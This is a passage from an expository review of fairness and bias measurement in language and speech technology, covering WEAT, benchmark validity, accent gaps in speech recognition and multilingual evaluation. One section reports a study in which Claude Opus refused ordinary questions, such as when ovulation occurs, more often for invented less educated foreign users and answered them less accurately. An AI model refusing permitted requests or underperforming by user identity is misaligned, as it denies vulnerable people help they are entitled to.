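| Coreference (WinoBias) | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech aimed at men or women | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech detection in white- and African-American-sounding tweets | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The first row is good evidence that the original failure came partly from comparing different biases. It also shows how narrow WEAT's predictions are, because a score based on school subjects barely predicts a bias about jobs.

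The high correlations probably overstate how well WEAT would work in practice. Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings using expanded versions of the same word lists they then used for WEAT. This produced large differences in the association that WinoBias tests. Unaltered embeddings would differ less, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation.

For hate speech, matching the words made little difference. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word does not necessarily make a tweet hateful, so associations between single words may be a poor guide to how a detector handles whole tweets. WinoBias results are easier for WEAT to predict because WinoBias also tests which pronouns a program links to which jobs.

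Even for coreference, where WEAT correlated strongly with bias, a WEAT score of zero did not mean fair behaviour. Katô and Miyao found that when WEAT was zero, the coreference program still performed about 10 points better on stereotypical sentences than on the others. A developer who stopped work at that point would have left much of the bias in place.

### Tests of larger language models

WEAT uses a single embedding for each word, but newer language models compute a different one for each context, so researchers have adapted the test to these models. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared such adaptations with extrinsic metrics on 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. The extrinsic metrics covered mistakes in detecting toxic comments and the tone of text the models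 wrote about different groups. For each metric, Cao and colleagues calculated how much the scores varied between groups, then checked whether models with more variation on one metric also had more on another.

The correlations for toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were both positive and statistically significant. With 19 models, a correlation stronger than 0.46 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 20. Only 12 models were suitable for the tests of generated text, which raises that threshold to about 0.58. The study could therefore have missed moderate correlations, but it does not support treating an intrinsic score as a general guide to fairness.

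Matching the kind of bias measured by the intrinsic and extrinsic tests helped here too. One intrinsic metric had used pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the extrinsic tests concerned toxicity. When Cao and colleagues replaced those words with toxic and non-toxic ones, eight of the nine correlations with toxicity tests rose and the ninth stayed the same. For gender, the correlation with toxicity in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Many of the nine correlations were still not significant.

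Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, found that the choice of text also matters. They used an intrinsic metric called compression, which measures how easily a second program can extract gender from a model's internal numbers. The application was predicting people's occupations from short biographies. Compression computed on the same biographies explained 57% of the variation in one measure of bias in the application (r² = 0.567), while compression computed on WinoBias sentences explained 2.5% (r² = 0.025).

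An intrinsic metric has limited practical value if it predicts bias only when computed on the application's own data, because anyone with that data could often measure the application's bias directly. To have incremental validity, the intrinsic score would have to add something to the direct measurement, such as a clue to the cause of the bias.

### Reliability of the bias scores

Unreliable scores may explain some of the weak correlations, since random error hides real relations. One source of error is the choice of words. According to *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023), word lists in this research are usually small, and many studies have no neutral words for comparison. If each list of jobs contains eight words drawn from a larger set, a WEAT effect size near zero has a standard error of about 0.5, so its 95% interval extends about one unit either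 way on a scale from −2 to 2. Without neutral words, researchers also cannot tell how large an effect an arbitrary list would produce.

*Undesirable Biases in NLP* reports that word lists with similar meanings can produce contradictory WEAT results. The paper recommends several checks from psychology, such as comparing alternative versions of a test and retraining a model from a different random starting point. A bias score that changes after retraining may reflect one training run more than the method or data behind it.

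Tests of newer models also need sentences to put the words in. Researchers often use templates with almost no content, such as "This is the" followed by a job, on the assumption that the template won't affect the result. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*. They drew 20 random sets of jobs and used each template to measure how biased a model was about each set. Neutral templates would have ranked the sets in nearly the same order, but many correlations between templates were weak, and some were negative. Even "There is the …" and "The … is there" had a slightly negative correlation.

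Random sets of jobs from a single list may not differ much in bias, which would lower the correlations even if the templates were sound. But the templates agreed better when the researchers used the model's representation of the job word instead of its representation of the whole sentence, so at least some of the disagreement came from how they measured bias.

Extrinsic metrics have similar problems. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 continue five prompts 100 times each and used a program to judge the tone. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of negative continuations from 4.6% to 15.6%, so two laboratories could get quite different scores for the same model by choosing different settings.

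The make-up of a test set can reverse the apparent direction of bias. In the biographies that Orgad and Belinkov used, over 90% of the nurses were women. On the original test set, the precision gap between women and men correlated at 0.71 with the share of women in each occupation. When the researchers balanced the numbers of women and men in each occupation, the correlation became −0.80 or −0.89, depending on the method. The correlation for the recall gap barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75.

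For example, a program might correctly identify 80% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, but wrongly label as nurses 200 of 10,000 women and 50 of 10,000 men who aren't nurses.

| Test set | Precision for women | Precision for men |
|---|---|---|
| 900 female and 100 male nurses | 720 ÷ 920 = 78% | 80 ÷ 130 = 62% |
| 100 of each | 80 ÷ 280 = 29% | 80 ÷ 130 = 62% |

The program behaves the same way in both rows. In the first, the many female nurses hide the program's tendency to mistake other women for nurses. Orgad and Belinkov recommend using balanced test sets and either reporting several metrics or explaining why one matters most for the harm in question.

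### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

Another approach compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs contain thousands of such pairs, written by crowd workers. In each pair, one sentence is meant to express a stereotype and the other to contradict it or apply it to another group. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotypical sentence a higher probability, and the ideal is 50%.

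Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined these datasets in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*. The title refers to a StereoSet item that begins with someone liking Norwegian salmon and continues with an exchange student who is good at either art or football. StereoSet labels the item as a test of racial stereotypes, but it is unclear what stereotype it contains, and a preference for either continuation would have no obvious connection to race.

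Some test items do not measure social bias. One CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish horse with an American horse, neither of which is a disadvantaged social group. A StereoSet item compares a caring mother with a mean one. The harmful stereotype would be that mothers are more caring than fathers, but the item never mentions fathers, so a model's preference for "caring" does not show that it has absorbed that stereotype.

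Another fault is that some items partly measure knowledge of language and the world, which adds construct-irrelevant variance to the scores. In one pair, Vince is either "poor" or "rich" and therefore has very little money. Any competent model should prefer "poor" because the other sentence makes no sense. In another pair, a construction worker's wheelbarrow or wheelchair gets stuck in gravel. "Wheelbarrow" is much more common in that setting, so a model may prefer it regardless of what it associates with disability.

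Blodgett and colleagues inspected samples of about 100 pairs from each part of four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs with no fault | Pairs with no fault or only basic ones, such as typos |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, variations within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choice of next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, where the answer requires world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, where grammar is enough | 38% | 48% |
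| Winogender, a similar pronoun test | 58% | 59% |

Suppose only 3% of the 1,508 pairs in CrowS-Pairs measured stereotyping and the rest were noise. A model that chose the stereotype in 90% of the valid pairs and in half of the others would score 0.03 × 90 + 0.97 × 50, or 51.2%. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so the score would be indistinguishable from the ideal 50% even though the model was heavily biased. The real effect is probably less extreme, since a flawed pair may still contain some information about stereotypes.

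A score of 50% is also an odd definition of fairness, because a model could reach it by preferring stereotypes about one group and rejecting those about another. Comparing the two sentences in a pair doesn't show whether the model would ever write either one, and some stereotypes are so demeaning that a good model should assign both versions a very low probability.

The results for WinoBias affect the dispute over WEAT because researchers had used WinoBias as the criterion for judging WEAT. In one of the faulty WinoBias items, a supervisor berates an accountant for "his poor behavior". In the answer key, "his" refers to the supervisor, but most readers would probably choose the accountant. A high correlation between WEAT and WinoBias therefore shows only that WEAT agrees with another imperfect test.

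### BBQ and questions without enough information

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, consists of questions about people. In the ambiguous questions, the text mentions two people but doesn't contain the answer. For example, a model might be told that a girl and a boy took a mathematics class and asked which of them was bad at mathematics. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. Other versions add a sentence that answers the question, to test whether a model follows the evidence when it contradicts a stereotype.

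For ambiguous questions, the bias score combines how often the model guesses with how often its guesses match the stereotype:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of guesses that match the stereotype − 1)

If a model correctly declines to choose in 90% of cases and 80% of its guesses match the stereotype, its score is 0.1 × (2 × 0.8 − 1), or 0.06. If another model declines in half the cases and 60% of its guesses match, its score is 0.5 × (2 × 0.6 − 1), or 0.10. The second model gets the worse score, although its guesses are less stereotyped, because it guesses five times as often.

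A model that always declines to answer scores zero. Declining is the right behaviour on these questions, but it is weak evidence about how the model handles tasks where it can't decline. A model that ranks ten job applicants has to put someone first, and a model that writes a story has to give the hero some characteristics.

Developers have used BBQ as evidence of progress. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) note in *Bias in Language Models* that Google tested PaLM 2 with it and that Anthropic reported an improvement from Claude 1 to Claude 2. They doubt that many users would ask a model to guess whether an unspecified girl or boy is better at mathematics. They call such tests "trick tests" because the tests are meant to provoke biased answers in situations that rarely occur in ordinary use.

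### Short tests and longer outputs

Lum and colleagues tested whether short bias tests predict bias in more realistic tasks. They compared seven models from Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Flan-PaLM families. The short tests used WinoBias sentences and the probability that a male or female word would follow a phrase such as "accountant is". For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about children who grow up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users for product designers, and short texts for people learning English. A program classified each text as being about a man or a woman by counting its pronouns.

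The researchers used three metrics, which can differ even on the same texts. Neutrality is the average distance from an equal split between men and women in each job. Skew is the average excess of men over women. Stereotype is the average excess of texts that match the typical gender for the job. Here is how three invented models would score if they wrote only about nurses and mechanics:

| What the model writes | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
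|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses are women and all mechanics are men | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone is a woman | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Half of each job are women | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ideal score on all three is zero. The first model follows the stereotype every time but has no skew, so a developer who reported only skew would miss the stereotyping.

Among the three Llama 2 models, the one with 13 billion parameters was the least biased on every short test, but in only two of the nine combinations of realistic task and metric. Choosing one of the three models at random would have identified the least biased one in about three of the nine. The results for the four Google models were similar.

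Nine overlapping comparisons of three models are too few to rule out a weak relation, but noise in the realistic tests is unlikely to explain the failure. Each Llama model wrote 30 texts about each of 40 jobs, so the skew score, which ranges from −1 to 1, has a standard error of at most about 0.03. Random error of that size could reverse the order of two models only if their scores were nearly tied.

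Bias on one realistic task also did not reliably predict bias on another. A model that wrote relatively balanced bedtime stories did not necessarily write balanced descriptions of users. This counts against the idea that a model has one general level of gender bias that any good test would reveal. Bias in each task may be closer to a separate construct. If so, a company that wants a fair story generator would have to test the stories it produces.

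Lum and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier, and current chatbots may behave differently. They wrote the prompts themselves, without systematically reviewing how people phrase such requests. They also did not measure harm, such as whether a stereotyped story influences what jobs a child considers. Their result is good evidence that scores on short tests do not carry over to longer texts, but only indirect evidence about the effect on people.

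### The case for measuring associations

Despite these failures, WEAT can still be useful for studying what language contains, as Caliskan and colleagues proposed. They found "recoverable and accurate imprints" of historical biases in text, including harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words, and others that reflected the actual distribution of men and women across careers. A historian could use the test to study how newspapers described women in different decades. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues accept this use. In Messick's view, validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score, so a WEAT score can be valid evidence about a collection of text even if it is poor evidence about a hiring program.

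*Undesirable Biases in NLP* also defends measuring bias inside models. If a translation program keeps rendering doctors as men, an extrinsic test can show how often this happens but not what in the model causes it. A good internal measure could help find the cause. It could also help developers anticipate bias in uses they haven't tested, which is valuable because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task.

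The second benefit depends on whether bias carries over from one task to another, and Lum and colleagues found little sign that it does. If models rank in different orders on two tasks, a single internal score cannot predict their behaviour in both. Several narrower measures might do better, as the results for matched word lists suggest, but researchers would have to validate each one for its task.

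### Evidence that would validate a fairness metric

Validating a bias test has to start with a specific harm. Orgad and Belinkov give the example of a program that filters job applications. If it accepts 80% of qualified men but only 70% of qualified women, qualified women clearly lose opportunities. A WEAT score showing that word embeddings associate men with careers has no such clear consequence.

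Equal treatment is not always the right standard. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* points out that a system for detecting heart disease may need to take a patient's sex into account. Someone therefore has to decide which differences in treatment are unfair before anyone can test whether a metric predicts them.

The next step is an audit, in which researchers give a system realistic cases that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name. Suppose they submit 1,000 qualified applications twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The system accepts 40 of them only under the man's name and 20 only under the woman's. The acceptance rates differ by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8, so the gap is probably real. An audit needs many cases to detect a gap this small. The test of ChatGPT Health described earlier, for example, could not settle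 whether the model under-triaged Black patients more often than white ones.

Names are also imperfect signals. Blodgett and colleagues note that nobody had tested whether the pairs of names in CrowS-Pairs reliably indicate race. A name may also suggest a person's age or social class, so researchers need several names per group and evidence of how people understand them. An audit can still show that a system responds to the names, even if the reason is unclear.

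To validate a metric, researchers would then repeat the audit on many systems and check whether systems with worse scores on the metric also have larger gaps. Noise in the audits would limit the correlation. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of 1 point across systems, and each audit has a standard error of 0.8 points, the audit results have a reliability of about 0.61, and even a perfect metric would correlate with them at about 0.78. With 5,000 applications per system instead of 1,000, that limit would rise to about 0.94.

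That would test the order claim. To test the gain claim, developers would change a system to improve its score, and auditors would measure unfair treatment by the old and new versions without knowing which was which. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with test data instead of real decisions, and found that lowering the WEAT score did not reliably reduce the gaps.

Even a well-designed audit of a model doesn't measure how people act on the model's output. A recruiter might correct a biased ranking, follow it, or trust it more when it confirms an existing prejudice. The strongest evidence would therefore be records of which qualified applicants recruiters interviewed when using each system.

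## Average scores and users of other dialects and languages

Researchers can compare how well a system works for different people instead of testing it for stereotypes. According to the distribution claim, a system with a good average score serves every group well. Speech recognition is convenient for testing this claim because one system has to transcribe people with many accents and its mistakes are easy to count.

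### Word error rate and what its average hides

The usual metric is word error rate (WER). A program lines up the system's output with a human transcript and counts the mistakes:

WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words in the human transcript

If someone says "do not take the red tablets with milk" and the system writes "do take the bread tablets with with milk", it has deleted "not", replaced "red" and inserted a second "with". The word error rate (WER) is 3 errors ÷ 8 spoken words, or 37.5%. A lower rate is better, and the rate can exceed 100% if the system inserts many words. WER counts every error equally, although losing "not" is far more dangerous than repeating "with".

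Like average accuracy, average word error rate (WER) can improve while the system gets worse for a minority of users. If WER falls from 5% to 4% for 95% of users and rises from 35% to 40% for the other 5%, the average still falls from 6.5% to 5.8%. With these proportions, a one-point drop for the majority can offset a rise of up to 19 points for the minority.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, compared the medium and large versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on a collection of volunteers' recordings. The large version had a lower word error rate (WER) overall, 11.0% compared with 12.6%, but a higher one on the 511 recordings of people with Indian accents, 19.0% compared with 13.2%. It misheard fewer words but added many that nobody had said. For example, it transcribed a sentence about police officers as "the 1st day of the 1st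 day of the 1st day of". One such loop can add many words, so a few recordings may account for much of the increase.

### Speech recognition since 2020

The best-known evidence of unequal service, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by speaker age, gender and clip length. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system, the best overall, had a higher error rate for Black speakers (27%) than Apple's, the worst overall, had for white speakers (23%).

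These averages may understate the difference in usefulness. The researchers assumed that a transcript with a WER above 50% is useless. By that standard, 23% of the Black speakers' clips produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips. That is a 14-fold difference, although the average error rates differ by a factor of less than two.

Pronunciation explains the gap better than the topics of the interviews do. Topics and vocabulary could have differed because the white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, but the gap was just as large on short phrases that people in both groups had said in identical words. The gap also nearly disappeared for Black speakers in Rochester, New York, who used fewer features of African American English.

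Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, studied how speech recognition errors affect African American users. The errors made participants feel othered, a harm that word error rate (WER) does not measure.

Newer systems make far fewer errors, but the gap remains. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers on recordings of Americans who all read sentences from the same set. Black speakers had the highest WER of any ethnic group on all nine. Two of the systems show why the size of the gap is not enough to judge fairness:

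| System | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points |

A company that chose the system with the smaller gap would give both groups more errors. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as the relative difference.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, examined whether gaps between accents narrowed across 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025. On each of eight datasets, they compared a standard accent, usually mainstream American, with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time on only two datasets. On one of those two, it had been growing again in the latest releases.

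With 16 systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate decline. The systems also came from different developers with different aims. The largest setback, a rise of 65 points for one accent, was between a version of Whisper and a Meta system designed to cover many more languages. The comparison is good evidence that newer systems are not reliably better for every accent, but it does not show how successive versions of one product change.

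Developers' own tests often cannot detect such setbacks. Only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations developers reported for these systems took accents into account. One dataset, VoxPopuli, has 1,800 hours of transcribed speech, of which 29 are accented English. If a system's WER on those 29 hours rose by 20 points, its average over the whole dataset would rise by only about 0.3 points.

### Counting speakers or counting languages

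An average across languages also depends on how much weight each language gets. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, propose a measure that makes this choice explicit. A language's utility is the system's score in that language divided by the best possible score, or by the best score in any language if the maximum is unknown. Its weight depends on the number of speakers and an exponent τ between 0 and 1:

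weight = speakers^τ ÷ sum of speakers^τ over all languages

global utility = sum of weight × utility over all languages

With τ = 1, every speaker counts equally. With τ = 0, every language does. Here are three invented languages:

| Language | Speakers | Utility | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| B | 90 million | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
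| C | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Weighting the languages by number of speakers gives an average score of 0.81 + 0.054 + 0.001, or about 0.87. Weighting them equally gives (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.53. The choice of weighting also changes what a developer should do next. Raising A's score from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.045 to the speaker-weighted average, while raising C's from 0.1 to 0.6 adds only 0.005. In the equally weighted average, the improvement to C adds ten times as much as the improvement to A.

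For most of the tasks that Blasi and colleagues examined, global utility was much higher when they weighted languages by number of speakers than when they weighted all languages equally. They also found that the wealth of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did.

Blasi and colleagues' measure assumes that a system's score equals the share of the possible benefit it provides, though they acknowledge that the relation between scores and true utility may be more complicated. For translation they use BLEU, whose values are not comparable across languages. A low global figure can reflect missing tests as well as poor performance. The question-answering benchmarks in their data covered at most 17 of the world's roughly 6,500 languages, and a system may work tolerably in a language that nobody has tested.

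### Exams translated from English

Developers often translate an English benchmark to test language models in other languages. They commonly use MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had people review 2,850 MMLU questions. The reviewers judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Most of the questions about Western culture concerned the United States.

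A Swahili translation of a question about American law tests whether a model can discuss American law in Swahili. A lawyer in Nairobi would have little use for that ability, and the score does not measure the model's knowledge of Kenyan law. Even a perfect translation therefore has weaker content validity for Swahili speakers than the original has for Americans.

When native speakers reviewed machine translations of the questions, they edited 36.9% of them. A wrong answer to a garbled question is weak evidence of how the model would handle one written by a native speaker.

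Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language on the full sample, on its culturally specific questions, and on the remaining questions. Compared with the full-sample ranking, an average of 5.7 models changed rank on the culturally specific questions and 3.4 on the others. This comparison exaggerates the effect of culture. The other questions make up 72% of the full sample, so their ranking has to resemble the full one more closely. The culturally specific set is also smaller, which makes its scores noisier, and more than half of it comes from the humanities, compared with a tenth of the rest. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting scores on the two sets separately, which is useful whatever the cause of the difference.

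### A gap in service or a fault in the test

If a model scores 70% in English and 55% in Swahili, Swahili speakers may be getting worse answers, or the Swahili test may be worse. The concept of measurement invariance separates these possibilities. It requires a test to work the same way across groups, so that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of answering a question correctly, whichever group they belong to. For a translated benchmark, the groups are the languages, and each model takes the test once in every language.

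Researchers check for invariance one question at a time, using the formula from the discussion of professional work, in which the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty. Suppose a model has an ability of 1 in English and every question has a difficulty of 0, so it answers 73% of them correctly. If its chance on every question is 50% in Swahili, the simplest explanation is that its ability in Swahili is 0. But if its chance on one question is only 12% while the others stay at 50%, that question is two units harder in Swahili than the others. Psychologists call this differential item functioning.

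Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for these shifts using the answers of about 100 open models. They estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language, then used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty ranks to put the languages on a common scale. Compared with English, difficulty shifted significantly for 48.3% of the remaining questions in a translated mathematics test and 31.8% of those in Global MMLU. The share was highest for Swahili on Global MMLU, at 69%. On the affected questions, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points on average.

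This is strong evidence against comparing scores across languages as if the translated tests were identical. Differences between the translated tests matter less for ranking models within a language. Dhar and colleagues used one language's data to select half of the questions, and the resulting ranking of models correlated with the full ranking in another language at about 0.95 for mathematics and at 0.88 for MMLU.

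The method has two limitations. If a poor translation makes every question harder by the same amount, the stable questions shift too, and the bad translation looks like low ability. A shift in a single question may mean either that the translator made a mistake or that the models do not know a Swahili term that users would expect them to understand. Dhar and colleagues suggest translating such questions again or removing them, but removing a sound question would hide a real gap. Asking people fluent in both languages to answer both versions would help. If they do equally well on each, the lower score in Swahili is more likely to reflect a weakness of the models.

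### The same question from different users

Another way to avoid the problem is to keep the question the same and change only the description of the person asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short invented biography before each multiple-choice question. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 science questions in one of their experiments.

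| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |

Claude Opus did far worse when given the less educated Iranian's biography, while GPT-4 performed almost the same with every biography. Llama 3 did badly with all of them, including the educated American's, so its results are poor evidence of discrimination against disadvantaged users. Across the experiments, Claude Opus refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. For example, it refused to tell a Russian villager when ovulation usually occurs, although it answered the same question for other users.

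Because the questions and correct answers were identical, a faulty test cannot explain the differences. It is much less certain how large the differences would be in ordinary use. Few people describe themselves before asking a science question, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that their biographies were caricatures. Some of Claude's replies imitated broken English, so the model may have treated the biography as a character to play. All three models are also long out of date.

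The way people write is a more natural signal. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying quality. They rated the English from 1 to 4 on qualities such as content, vocabulary and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They collected answers from 34 open models and had another model grade them out of 5. Each one-level improvement in a quality of the prompt was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the answer's grade. Going from the lowest to the highest level on the most influential quality was associated with a gain of 0.42 points, about twice the 0.21 points associated with a tenfold increase in model size.

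Broken grammar is probably not the only cause. When the researchers compared requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. Content had a positive effect, but a prompt that scores low on content may leave out details that any assistant would need, as patients' messages did in the Oxford trial. The grades are also imperfect, correlating at 0.55 with human ratings. Zhou and colleagues provide fairly good evidence that people who express a request less clearly get worse first answers, but the translations may differ from what learners of English write.

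### Current models in dialects and smaller languages

Dialect tests often measure something other than how well a model helps users. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that leading models struggled to identify and write varieties of English such as Nigerian and Philippine English. It argues that a model cannot reliably understand users whose dialect it cannot identify, but a person can easily understand a Nigerian speaker without knowing where the speaker comes from.

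*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes a test with real conversations, which most earlier studies had lacked. The models' ability to recognise features of the dialect did not carry over to using them in replies. But not every speaker would want a chatbot to imitate their dialect, so using more of its features would not necessarily serve speakers better. To test directly whether a model serves them equally well, researchers could give it the same request in African American English and in standard American English and check whether the answers are equally correct.

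How much scores drop in low-resource languages, those with little digital text, depends heavily on the task and the model. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 on mathematics in English and 96.4 in low-resource languages. On questions about a text, its score fell from 87.9 to 81.7. The scores of open-weight models, which anyone can download, fell much more. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests whether a text keeps its meaning after translation into other languages and back. The older Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 with high-resource languages and 79.4 with low-resource ones, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 79.0 to 27.8. A small gap in mathematics is weak evidence that a model handles the language well in general, because much of a mathematics problem is the same in every language.

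Some gaps between languages are narrowing. In *M-GATE* (2026), average translation scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive models for low-resource languages, but only from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource languages. The high scores had little room to rise, which explains part of the difference, but the improvement in low-resource languages is also large. African languages still have the lowest average scores for every model compared in the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026).

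Ranking models by their English scores can also give a different order from ranking them by how evenly they perform across languages. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had the best English score, 0.489, but also the largest average loss in other languages, 0.101. GPT-5.6 Terra lost only 0.062. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore averaged about 0.39 in other languages, so GPT-5.6 Terra would serve speakers of those languages better on average only if its English score were above 0.45. As with speech recognition, a buyer needs the score in each language as well as the gap from English.

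### The cost of reporting by group

Publishing each group's results would reveal many of these differences, but scores for small groups are less reliable. If a model answers 80% of 2,000 questions correctly, the standard error is 0.9 points. For a group with only 100 of those questions, the standard error is 4 points, so a real drop from 80% to 74% could easily go unnoticed. Measuring 20 groups as precisely as the overall average would take 40,000 questions.

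The precision of an average error rate depends on the number of speakers as well as the number of recordings. Koenecke and colleagues report a standard error of 0.4 points for Black speakers, whose 2,141 clips came from only 73 people. Clips of the same person tend to have similar error rates. If the correlation within each speaker were 0.2, a calculation that treated the clips as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of about 2.6. The true figure would then be about 1 point, which is still small beside the 16-point gap they found, but the correction could make a 2-point gap unconvincing.

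Testers also need to know who belongs to which group. Metzger and colleagues began with 39 possible speech datasets but used only four, partly because several of the others lacked information on speakers' accents.

Picking out the group with the lowest score can also exaggerate inequality. Suppose 20 groups all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each group's score has a standard error of 4 points. The lowest of the 20 scores will average about 72.5%, which looks like a serious inequality although none exists. Testers can avoid this by using half of the data to find the worst-served group and the other half to measure its score.

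Statisticians can also make small groups' scores less erratic by moving each one towards the overall average:

adjusted score = overall average + reliability × (group's score − overall average)

If a group's score has a reliability of 0.5, a group that scores 72% when the average is 80% gets an adjusted score of 76%. Adjusted scores are closer to the truth on average, but the adjustment shrinks differences most for the smallest groups, whose scores are the least reliable. A small group that the system serves badly will therefore tend to look better served than it is, unless the report also gives its unadjusted score and the number of people tested.
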